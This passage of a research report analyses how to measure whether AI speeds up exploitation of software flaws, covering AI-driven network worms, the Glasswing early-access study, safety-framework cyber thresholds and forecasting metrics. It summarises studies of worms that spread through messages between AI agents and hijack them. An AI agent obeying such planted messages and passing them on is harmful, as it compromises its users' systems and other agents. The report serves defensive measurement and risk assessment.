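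The test network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one deliberately planted flaw and could reach all the others. The network had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection system. The 62% is therefore the share of vulnerable, undefended machines infected within a week, not a forecast for a company's network. However, the researchers used a fairly small model and left out features that would have helped the worm hide.

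### Which parameter AI changes

The experiment least supports the idea that AI makes worms spread faster. An AI-driven worm has to reason about each target, whereas Slammer only had to send its code. Faster hardware and better models should raise K, but defenders would still have more time than they had against Slammer in 2003.

How much time defenders have depends on the shape of the growth. If K is constant at the logistic estimate of 0.7 infections per day, they could bring R₀ down to 1 by cleaning and protecting infected machines within 35 hours on average. If the first copy alone infected 3.3 machines a day, as linear growth from the start implies, they would have about 7 hours. Organisations that detect intruders quickly could meet either deadline, but no human team could have cleaned up the Slammer worm fast enough.

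The larger change is probably in the number of machines a worm can infect. Suppose a network has 20 different flaws, each present on a random 10% of the machines. A worm that uses one flaw can infect at most 10% of them. If a worm can use n flaws, each present on a share u of the machines, then:

vulnerable share = 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

With u = 10% and n = 20, the vulnerable share is 88%. It would be much smaller if the same neglected machines had most of the flaws, as is likely in practice. In the extreme case where the same 10% of machines have all 20 flaws, the versatile worm can't infect more machines than the simple one.

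The formula also shows why such a worm is harder to stop by patching. If owners remove one of the 20 flaws everywhere, a worm that depends on that flaw alone can't spread at all, but the vulnerable share for the versatile worm only falls from 88% to 86%. Halving the prevalence of every flaw reduces the share to 64%. The versatile worm differs only in degree from some older worms, which also had several ways to spread. Nimda, in 2001, is thought to have had at least five.

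Guan and colleagues provide some evidence that their worm is versatile. Its average success rate was 52% against known software flaws with CVE identifiers and 55% against more general weaknesses, such as bad settings and default passwords. But they planted a flaw on every machine, so we can't tell from the experiment how many machines such a worm could infect in an ordinary network.

A general weakness, such as a default password on one company's server, has no CVE record, disclosure date or patch, so it has no time-to-first-exploit. For a worm that uses such weaknesses, analysts have to start the compromise curve at the worm's release and include every reachable machine in the fleet.

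New flaws can still extend the worm's reach. The researchers set up three more machines with vulnerabilities disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended, and gave the worm access to public information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three machines, the information included exploit instructions, so these results mostly show that the worm can use published exploits. They don't establish how soon after disclosure a worm could exploit a flaw, although the paper suggests it could do so within hours.

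AI could also help people develop exploits for conventional worms sooner. That would leave K unchanged but move the release to an earlier date, when more of the fleet is unpatched. This is the worst combination in the model, because the worm would still spread at network speed and would start with more targets.

### Worms that spread through agents' messages

Another kind of worm spreads through messages between AI agents and doesn't need a conventional software flaw. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested one on isolated copies of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40% to 84% depending on the language model behind the agent.

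The researchers then projected an outbreak among 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per "interaction cycle". At the highest success rate, each infected agent infects 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others in the first cycle. The paper calls this one-cycle figure R₀, although R₀ normally counts new infections over the whole time an agent stays infected.

The paper gives two estimates, about five cycles and about seven or eight, for how long such an outbreak would take to reach nearly all the agents it can. The second fits the model, but the first is too short for an outbreak that starts with one agent. The number infected grows at most 5.2-fold per cycle, so after five cycles it would be at most about 3,800, which is less than 10% of the agents the outbreak can reach.

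The projection depends more on its assumptions about contact. It treats any two agents as equally likely to meet, but real agents may keep exchanging messages with the same few partners. If the 40,000 agents worked in closed groups of six, each would still have five contacts, but a worm that started in one group would never infect more than six agents. The tests don't settle this because they followed chains of infection for only five steps.

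The model also assumes that cleaned agents can catch the worm again, so it predicts that 37–58% would remain infected even if owners cleaned half of all infected agents every cycle. Yet the paper found that OpenClaw's existing sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the system, stopped the worm completely. If owners turned on the sandbox whenever they cleaned an agent, cleaned agents would join the recovered group and the outbreak would eventually end.

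Most importantly for timing, a cycle has no stated length. Eight cycles would take four hours if agents exchanged messages every 30 minutes, and eight days if they did so once a day. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) suggests that a worm could infect all reachable agents within minutes if the agents run scheduled tasks often enough. Zha and Wang tested chains of only three steps, inferred the speed from the agents' schedules, and reported no measured times.

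## Testing whether AI caused a change in the timings

To test whether AI made attackers faster, researchers need a comparison group that had less help from AI but went through the same changes in detection, record-keeping and crime. A falling trend alone doesn't show that AI was the cause, because those other changes could also have shortened the recorded times.

The most careful comparison so far is Mosk's study of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. However, the study concerns defenders' use of AI. No published study appears to measure how much AI has sped up real attackers.

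### Rival explanations

At least five other changes could make exploitation look faster, or actually make it faster, without attackers using AI:

| Explanation | Effect on the figures | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Better detection | Security companies notice the first attack sooner | Use the same sensors and rules throughout |
| More catalogues | Listings follow attacks more closely | Compare only years with the same catalogues |
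| Different products | Products that attackers exploit early make up more of the data | Compare flaws in the same kind of product |
| More professional crime | Groups with money write or buy exploits before disclosure | Follow the same groups over time |
| More disclosure | Attackers have more new flaws to choose from | Give both the fixed-window rate and the count |

A change in the mix of products can greatly alter the share of exploited flaws that are zero-days, even if attackers get no faster. Mosk followed flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. Zero-days made up 57% of the exploited flaws in Glasswing firms' products and 25% of those in Chinese firms' products. With equal numbers of exploited flaws from each group, the overall zero-day share would be 41%. If Glasswing products accounted for 80% of the exploited flaws, it would be 51%. The mix does change in practice. SecurityWeek's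 *Google* reports that attackers aimed a growing share of zero-days at businesses in 2025.

Professional attackers can also be fast without AI. SecurityWeek reports that spyware vendors and Chinese groups were behind the most 2025 zero-days among the cases Google could attribute, which were fewer than half of the total. VulnCheck (2026) found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks were first discovered through zero-day exploitation. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the attackers must have had private ones.

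When more flaws are disclosed, more are exploited quickly, even if attackers get no faster. Suppose attackers exploit one in 200 newly disclosed flaws within a month. If disclosures rise from 5,000 a month to 10,000, the number exploited within a month rises from 25 to 50. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. AI probably caused part of that increase by helping defenders find flaws. AI could therefore lead to more attacks without giving any attacker uplift.

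The dates also limit how much of the change AI agents can have caused. The Zero Day Clock's median had already fallen 99% of the way to zero for flaws from 2023. Mayoral-Vilches, who otherwise argues that agents have transformed the threat, writes that the window "was already closing before agents arrived". An early milestone in that paper is an April 2024 test in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their descriptions and 7% when it didn't. At least half of the exploited flaws from 2023 have recorded exploitation dates earlier than that test.

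The early fall doesn't rule out an effect of AI since 2024, but a median that has reached zero days is a poor measure for detecting one.

### Who got access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself, seven other technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. IBM announced in May that it had joined. These 13 are the "Glasswing firms" in Mosk's study. They could use the model to find flaws in their own and open-source software, and many had started several weeks before the announcement.

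The study compares them with two other groups:

- 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic's terms barred them from all its models throughout the study.
- 26 large non-Chinese firms, made up of security companies, software firms, chip and network equipment makers, and banks. Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, so this comparison ends in May.

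The method is called difference-in-differences. If G is the result for Glasswing firms and C the result for the comparison group, then:

estimated effect = (G after − G before) − (C after − C before)

Subtracting the comparison group's change removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a general improvement in detection. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without Glasswing.

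At the launch, Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that it didn't name. Some of the 26 large non-Chinese firms used for comparison could be among them, which would make the estimated effect too small.

Mosk took the earliest date for each exploited flaw from CISA's and VulnCheck's catalogues and used fixed windows of one, two and three months. The data ran to 28 October 2026.

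### What happened after the launch

Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more flaws relative to Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Some of that increase may have come from Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026 and which Chinese firms also couldn't use. When Mosk estimates its effect separately, the increase linked to Mythos Preview falls to about 63%.

The share of Glasswing flaws that attackers exploited went down:

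| Outcome | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6% (not significant) |
| Exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7% (not significant) | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Exploited by the day of publication | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |

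The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws didn't change significantly relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Glasswing firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

If the share of published flaws that attackers exploit falls but the number they exploit stays the same, that suggests dilution. Suppose a firm publishes 100 flaws and attackers exploit two of them. AI then helps the firm find and publish 100 more, which attackers ignore. The exploited share falls from 2% to 1%, but the firm's customers face as many attacks as before.

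Dilution lowers the zero-day share in particular. Many zero-days become public because somebody notices an attack, whereas attackers usually aren't using the flaws that defenders find by searching code. Mosk therefore doesn't treat the lower zero-day share as proof that defenders got to flaws before attackers did. If they had, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. That fall would take time to appear, because attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used in mid-2026 before the launch.

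Dilution alone may not explain a two-thirds fall in the share. If the number of exploited flaws stayed the same, doubling the disclosures would only halve the share. For it to fall by two thirds, disclosures would have to triple, or double while the number of exploited flaws fell by about a third. The central estimate for the three-month count is a 34% fall, but the uncertainty is too large to distinguish that from no change.

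By contrast, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by roughly two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, in line with disclosures, so the share of flaws with such code stayed about the same. Relative to Chinese firms, the number rose less than disclosures did. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws, in which case more exploit code doesn't necessarily lead to more attacks.

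VulnCheck counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws with 2025 identifiers and linked much of the year's growth to AI-generated code, some of which didn't work. Counting exploit code without testing it could therefore make it seem that AI has sped up exploit development when it has only sped up publishing.

### How much the small numbers can show

Only 13 firms received the treatment, and they differ greatly in size. Microsoft and Google published about half of the Glasswing flaws before the launch and about two thirds in April and May, so anything unusual at those two companies could noticeably change the estimated share. With so few firms, the usual standard errors can also make a result look more certain than it is. Mosk calls the decline in exploitation "suggestive rather than established".

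Another weakness of the comparison of counts is that it includes only flaws published in the first two months after the launch, because the comparison firms may have gained access in June. At 6.5 a month, that is about 13 exploited Glasswing flaws.

Mosk says the counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change. The published standard errors support this for some windows and not for others:

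| Count for Glasswing firms | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within three months | −34% | −68% to +38% |
| Exploited within one month | +11% | −54% to +164% |
| N-days exploited within three months | −20% | −78% to +191% |

The n-day row matters most for attackers' speed because n-days are the flaws that attackers can exploit by studying a disclosure. The data are compatible with n-day exploitation almost tripling, but they can't show whether its speed changed. Only five Glasswing flaws from the launch period were first exploited in the 90 days after disclosure, too few to estimate a typical delay.

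### Why Chinese flaws look slow

For exploited flaws in Chinese products, the first evidence of exploitation comes a median of 175 days after publication, compared with a median of zero days for Glasswing products. This gap probably reflects differences in detection more than slower attacks on Chinese products.

Most of the exploited flaws in Chinese products are in devices such as routers and cameras, which criminals use to build botnets. Owners of home routers rarely investigate break-ins, while Glasswing firms have security teams that watch for attacks on their own products. CISA's catalogue, which focuses on US government networks, lists 6% of the exploited flaws in Chinese products and 72% of those in Glasswing firms' products, so most of the evidence on the Chinese products comes from VulnCheck.

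The median of zero also partly reflects how zero-days become public. When Microsoft learns of an attack on an unknown flaw, it investigates and publishes a CVE record, so evidence of exploitation exists by the day of publication. A zero in these cases doesn't mean that attackers built an exploit within hours of reading the record.

The difference in detection weakens the comparison with Chinese firms. Of the flaws eventually listed as exploited, the catalogues have evidence within 90 days of publication for 76% of Glasswing firms' flaws but only 38% of Chinese firms' flaws. In the main study period, only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws had evidence of exploitation within three months. Difference-in-differences can remove a gap in detection only if the gap stays constant. If VulnCheck became quicker at finding attacks on Chinese routers in 2026, the exploited share for Glasswing firms would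 seem to fall by comparison.

This is why the Glasswing firms are compared with the 26 large non-Chinese firms. Evidence that the 26 firms' flaws were exploited arrives about as quickly as it does for Glasswing firms, with 77% of the evidence for the 26 arriving within 90 days.

### Defenders' access is not attackers' uplift

Mosk's study measures what happened when some defenders got a better model. It doesn't measure how much AI helped attackers, because attackers had no access to Mythos Preview and the study has no data on which attackers used other models.

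The design would miss even a large AI speedup for attackers if it affected all products equally. If a public AI model had made every attacker twice as fast in April 2026, attacks on Glasswing products and on comparison products would both have sped up, and subtracting one change from the other would have cancelled out the effect. The number of exploited flaws stayed about the same relative to other firms, but attacks on everyone could still have risen.

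Attackers may also have changed targets. If Glasswing products became harder to attack, some attackers could have moved to the comparison firms' products, which would make Glasswing look more protective than it was overall. Independent researchers did change targets. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. The programme therefore had some effect on the comparison groups.

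The results still matter for attack timings because they suggest that the extra disclosures didn't give attackers many useful new targets within three months. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates each flaw's chance of exploitation over the next 30 days, gave the extra flaws scores similar to those of earlier flaws, so they were not obviously harmless. The result could change once attackers have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

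### Google's trend and VulnCheck's 1%

Two other analyses from 2026 seem to conflict. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation, while VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws that AI helped to discover.

Google recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives monthly averages of 18 for 2026 and 10.5 for 2025. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, which implies that n-days rose from roughly 3 a month to 7. Much of the zero-day increase came from August, which had 22. Without that month, the 2026 average would be about 9.4.

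These figures show that attackers are exploiting more flaws, but they do not measure how long attackers take. The link to AI is also weaker than the headline claim. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the researchers as saying only that "it is possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI to analyse patches and turn n-days into exploits. The analysis has no comparison group of attackers without AI, so it cannot rule out any of the five rival explanations.

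Its main example has the same problem. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within seven. But Greig's account contains no evidence that any of the six groups used AI to exploit it.

VulnCheck's finding is also about discovery. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%. That is about the same as VulnCheck's rate for all flaws in the first half of 2026. With so few cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be from 0.8% to 2.2%.

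The two equal rates may not be comparable. VulnCheck's catalogue gained 495 exploited flaws in those six months, and dividing them by about 35,000 new CVEs gives 1.4%. If VulnCheck calculated the overall rate this way, it includes many old flaws, whereas the AI-found flaws are mostly recent. About 0.6% of new flaws were exploited within 31 days, so attackers might be using AI-found flaws more readily than other new ones. One reason could be that AI-found flaws more often let an attacker run code remotely. Markovic reports that this was true of half the flaws Google classed as likely AI discoveries, compared with 26% of the others.

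Both analyses also miss many AI discoveries. CVE records have no standard tag for flaws found by AI, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE identifier. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings, but VulnCheck could link only 126 published CVEs to Project Glasswing, and attackers had exploited one of those. Mosk avoids the attribution problem by counting all of a firm's flaws, whoever found them, and estimates about 470 extra disclosures a month.

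| Analysis | What it counts | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Exploited flaws per month | 2025 and 2026 | Up by about two thirds |
| VulnCheck, in Poireault | Share of AI-found flaws exploited | AI-found flaws and all flaws | About the same, 1.3% |
| Mosk | Glasswing flaws exploited within a fixed window | Firms with and without Mythos Preview | Share down, number about the same |

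All three results can be true at once. Attackers could exploit more flaws in total, ignore nearly all AI-found flaws, and attack Glasswing products about as often as before. An attacker can also use AI to exploit a flaw that a person found, or exploit an AI-found flaw by hand, so the 1.3% doesn't directly measure how many attackers use AI.

The sources disagree about how large the overall increase was. VulnCheck's monthly average rose by 12%, from about 74 exploited flaws in 2025 to 83 in the first half of 2026, while Google's rose by about two thirds. Google's data include July and August, and Google tracks far fewer exploited flaws, so a few dozen extra cases change its average much more. VulnCheck also counts old flaws that attackers first exploited in 2026.

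The VulnCheck and Google data agree better on n-days. VulnCheck's count of n-days exploited within 31 days nearly doubled, from about 7 a month to 12 or 13, similar to the increase in Google's data. Garrity also reports that the median time from CVE publication to a listing in VulnCheck's catalogue fell from 120 days to 80. But flaws more than a year old fell from 36% of exploited flaws to 30%, and that alone would lower the median. The rise in early n-day exploitation is the result most worth testing for an effect of AI.

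### Designs that could isolate attackers' uplift

Researchers need to compare attacks in which AI could have helped a lot with similar attacks in which it could have helped little. Controlled trials can do this for exploit development, but not for the choices and delays of real criminals. Four other designs could use real attacks:

| Design | Comparison | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that suit AI | Flaws that a newly released model can and can't exploit, before and after its release | Test results for each flaw, exploitation dates, model release dates |
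| Loss of access | Groups whose AI accounts a provider closes and groups that keep theirs | Account records matched to known groups, dates of each group's attacks |
| Attackers' own files | Operations by the same group with and without AI | Timestamped files and AI logs from several operations |
| Decoys | Attacks by AI agents and by ordinary scripts on the same flaw | Arrival times and a reliable way to recognise AI agents |

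The comparison between flaws is probably the most practical because it doesn't require attackers' private records. Researchers would test each model on a large set of flaws and sort the flaws into three groups: those so simple that attackers never needed AI to exploit them quickly, those too hard for the model, and those in between, where AI should make the most difference.

Suppose the average delay before n-day exploitation falls from 20 days to 12 for the flaws in between after a model's release, and from 18 to 15 for the others. Then:

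estimated effect = (12 − 20) − (15 − 18) = −5 days

The 3-day fall for the other flaws could come from better detection or quicker cataloguing, so the method subtracts it. If the time fell as much for the simplest flaws as for the ones in between, AI would be an unlikely explanation. Repeating the test for several model releases would help, because one release might coincide with some other change.

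Sorting flaws by broad type may not be good enough. Mosk classed memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of its memory, as the type AI finds most easily. Yet disclosures of these flaws rose by about 90% at Glasswing firms relative to Chinese firms, while disclosures of other flaws rose by about 115%. Testing AI models on each flaw is more expensive but should better separate the flaws AI finds easily from the rest. The models' training data must end before the flaws became public, since training on a published exploit would make the flaw look easier than it was for attackers at the time.

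Account closures would provide more direct evidence. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that Google has documented state-sponsored groups from China, North Korea and Russia using AI for vulnerability research, but that doesn't show how much time these groups save. If a group took longer to exploit new flaws after losing its account, while similar groups didn't, the difference would be an estimate of the time AI had saved it. The estimate would be too low if the group switched to a downloadable model. The provider might also close the accounts of the most active groups first, which would make them hard to compare with the others.

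Attackers' files, such as those from the PaperCut campaign, could show where AI saved time within an operation, but investigators mostly recover files from careless attackers. Decoy systems would cover more attackers but record only attempts. Skilled groups may also be more likely to use AI agents, so a difference in arrival times between agents and other attackers could be due to skill instead of AI.

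Every design that relies on exploitation dates also needs enough cases. Suppose researchers compare two kinds of flaws before and after a model's release, with the cases spread evenly over the four groups. Let r be the factor by which AI multiplies the rate of early n-day exploitation. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of exploited flaws they need is roughly:

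N = 126 ÷ (ln r)²

To detect an effect, researchers need about 260 cases if AI doubles the rate and about 1,500 if it raises the rate by a third. VulnCheck recorded 75 n-days exploited within 31 days in the first half of 2026. At that pace, or 150 a year, collecting enough cases would take less than two years for a doubling and about ten years for an increase of one third.

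## Choosing metrics for capability thresholds and forecasts

A metric helps with a decision only if its value could change what people do. Suppose a company installs updates every 14 days. If the typical time-to-first-exploit falls from 5 days to 1, the company learns little, because attackers could already exploit a typical flaw before it installed the update. It would learn more by comparing the share of flaws that attackers exploit within 14 days with the share they exploit within 7, because the difference is roughly what it would gain by updating weekly.

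An AI developer deciding whether to release a model needs a metric it can measure beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises companies to begin with detailed threat scenarios. Each scenario should name the attacker, the flaws, the stages of the attack, the likely impact and the bottlenecks where AI would help most. Timing exploit development makes sense if the bottleneck is writing exploits, but it would miss the danger if the bottleneck is choosing targets.

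### What the safety frameworks measure

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and describe the safeguards a model needs once it crosses them. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting and testing thresholds for these threats can be difficult.

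OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has one cyber threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks.

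| Threshold | What the model can do | Evidence that a model has crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Success rate without human help, then a shorter time-to-campaign across many flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Number of well-defended systems it can exploit without human help |
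| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Predicted compromise curves with and without AI, combined with the harm per machine |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | None |

None of these cyber thresholds specifies a time. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to comply with a California law. The framework covers cyber offence and sorts capabilities into tiers, but the company's announcement doesn't define the tiers.

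All three companies do use speed in their thresholds for AI research. One of OpenAI's tests is whether a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and Google for progress substantially faster than historical rates. Their cyber thresholds probably differ because developers lack comparable data on attacks. Google notes that it can use information about its own research to judge whether AI is speeding it up, but no developer can time criminals' work in the same way.

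OpenAI's recent ratings are also based on what its models can do, not how fast they do it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

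OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised security model in November, and the headline results are again counts and success rates. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built working exploits for 948, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model. The thresholds may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

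Developers could add time to such tests by setting a limit and measuring what share of the flaws the model exploits within it. A threshold might be exploiting half of a set of recently patched flaws within 24 hours. In the Firefox test by Xiao and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview exploited eight of 18 flaws, or 44%, in about 12 hours, so it would have fallen just short of that threshold. The share is more useful to track than the hours, because owners take weeks to patch, so an exploit ready in one hour gives attackers little advantage over one that takes twelve.

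*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, criticises the High threshold as vague and points out that AI could greatly help human attackers before it automates their work. Tests of unaided agents can miss this help, and only a trial comparing people working with and without AI would detect it.

### Comparing the three metrics

| Test | Time-to-first-exploit | Time-to-campaign | Compromise curve |
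|---|---|---|---|
| Warning for the invented flaw | Day 5 | Day 30 | Day 51, when it reaches 10% |
| Measurable before a model's release | In part, by timing exploit development | In part, by testing separate stages | No, only predictable with a model |
| Link to harm | Weak | Moderate | Closest, though some machines matter far more than others |
| Distortion by reporting habits | Very easy, because quicker cataloguing alone can shorten it | Easy, unless every case uses the same type of evidence | Less sensitive to single dates, but very sensitive to missed victims |
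| Variation near zero | Almost none that matters | Some, except for fast worms | The final level can still vary widely |

Time-to-first-exploit gives the earliest warning, but it is also the first metric to stop being informative, because once the delay is only a few hours, shortening it further barely changes the share of machines compromised. It can fall below zero, but a more negative number means that attackers used the flaw for longer before disclosure, not that they worked faster.

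Fixed-window rates avoid this problem. Attackers exploited only about 0.6% of new flaws within 31 days in the first half of 2026, so that figure has plenty of room to rise. Capability test scores can also hit a limit. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' success rate on capture-the-flag exercises, in which they break into practice systems, rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. That rise gave early warning, but the rate could then increase by only 24 more percentage points, however much the models improved.

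Krishna and colleagues found that Amazon's Nova Premier did better than its predecessor on questions about cybersecurity but not on 40 capture-the-flag exercises. The newer model would therefore have been closer to a threshold based on knowledge, but not to one based on completed attacks.

The three metrics can disagree with one another too. Suppose "early" means within a week of disclosure and a "large" share means more than a quarter of the fleet. A campaign can't begin before the first attack, which leaves four ways for the metrics to diverge:

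| First exploit | Campaign | Share compromised | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | Small | In the fleet model, a campaign on day 5 compromises 13% of machines with a patch half-life of 14 days |
| Early | Late or never | Small | PHP2Shell attempts began four days before the patch, but no mass compromise was known by late October |
| Early | Late | Large | In the fleet model, a campaign on day 30 compromises 70% of machines with a patch half-life of 230 days |
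| Late | Late | Large | A fast worm first released on day 30 compromises 62% of the fleet; Slammer took about six months to appear |

The first exploit came early in three of these cases, but the outcomes ranged from no known mass compromise to the compromise of 70% of a fleet. For a worm that uses weaknesses with no disclosure date, as the AI-driven one did, only the compromise curve can be measured.

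### The Zero Day Clock's forecast

The Zero Day Clock predicts future exploitation times by fitting an exponential curve to its yearly medians:

median = a × e^(−b × (year − 2018))

Here a is the curve's value for 2018 and b sets how quickly it falls. The least-squares method chooses the a and b that make the squared differences between the curve and the data as small as possible in total. A number called R² then measures the fit:

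R² = 1 − (squared differences from the curve ÷ squared differences from the average)

Mayoral-Vilches cites a fitted curve with an R² of 0.98 that reaches a median of one day by 2028. An R² of 1 would mean the curve passes through every point.

Fitting the formula to the Clock's medians for 2018–2025, as of May 2026, gives nearly the same result. The best values are about 794 for a and 0.625 for b, with an R² of 0.985 and a forecast of 1.5 days for 2028. The fit is much worse for recent years than the R² suggests:

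| Year | Clock's median (days) | Fitted curve (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 | 794 |
| 2019 | 485 | 425 |
| 2020 | 231 | 228 |
| 2021 | 68 | 122 |
| 2022 | 68 | 65 |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 35 |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 19 |
| 2025 | 0 | 10 |

R² barely reflects the recent errors because they are small compared with the medians of the early years. The year 2018 alone accounts for 57% of the squared differences from the average, while the errors for 2023, 2024 and 2025 together lower R² by about 0.002. A high R² therefore mostly shows that the curve fits the years before CISA and VulnCheck had catalogues, when the dates were least reliable.

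The forecast is also odd because an exponential curve approaches zero but never reaches it, so the prediction for 2028 is higher than the median of zero that the Clock already records for 2025 and 2026.

Right truncation makes the R² even less meaningful, because an exponential curve can fit well even when attackers haven't become faster. The illustrative mix of zero-days and slow n-days that matched the Clock's 2018 row has a true median of 1,425 days in every year, but the medians observed in May 2026 fall from 770 days for 2018 to zero for 2025. An exponential curve fits those medians with an R² of 0.90 and predicts a median of about 70 days for 2028, one twentieth of the true figure.

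A better test would be to save the forecast, wait, and compare it with new data, using the same observation window for every year.

### A forecast question with a checkable answer

"Will time-to-exploit reach one day by 2028?" has no clear answer, because it doesn't specify the flaws, the dates or the statistic. A better question would be:

*Of the CVEs published from 1 January to 31 March 2027, how many will have a first exploitation date 1–31 days after publication in VulnCheck's catalogue as it stands on 31 May 2027?*

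Every flaw has the same 31-day window, and VulnCheck then has at least 30 more days to add late reports. The question excludes zero-days because attackers exploit them without studying a disclosure. Whoever writes the question should save a copy of the catalogue on 31 May and decide in advance how to handle withdrawn CVEs and changes in VulnCheck's rules.

A forecast can start from VulnCheck's count of 75 such n-days in the first half of 2026, or about 37 a quarter. VulnCheck grouped them by exploitation date, but because the delays are so short, grouping them by publication date should give a similar total. If the pace stayed the same and the cases were independent, the quarterly count would usually fall between about 26 and 50.

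Forecasters could then give a probability that the count will exceed 50. The Brier score measures how good such a forecast was:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast that the count will exceed 50 scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't.

A second question should cover the total number of CVEs, because the exploited share can fall while the number of exploited flaws hardly changes, as Mosk found for the Glasswing firms. Neither answer would show whether AI was the cause.

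### Estimating harm with a risk model

Google's threshold depends on expected harm, which no timing metric can supply by itself. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate it from four factors:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

They argue that capability thresholds alone are a poor guide because they don't measure risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it. Their method has six steps:

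1. Choose a set of representative attack scenarios. The paper has nine.
2. Build a model of each scenario from the four factors, using MITRE's ATT&CK framework to divide the attack into steps.
3. Estimate the factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, based on threat reports, past cases and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability. The researchers used scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.
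5. Ask experts how each factor would change at different benchmark scores.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total harm.

In a Delphi study of one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts, which let them cover more scenarios. A human expert checked the models' uplift estimates for implausible values.

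The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to the humans' but often predicted less uplift in quantities, such as the number of attackers. They were also less uncertain, but that isn't a reason to trust them more, since language models may give similar answers because they make the same mistakes.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but their method lets two experts who reach different totals see whether they disagree about the number of attackers or about the damage each one does.

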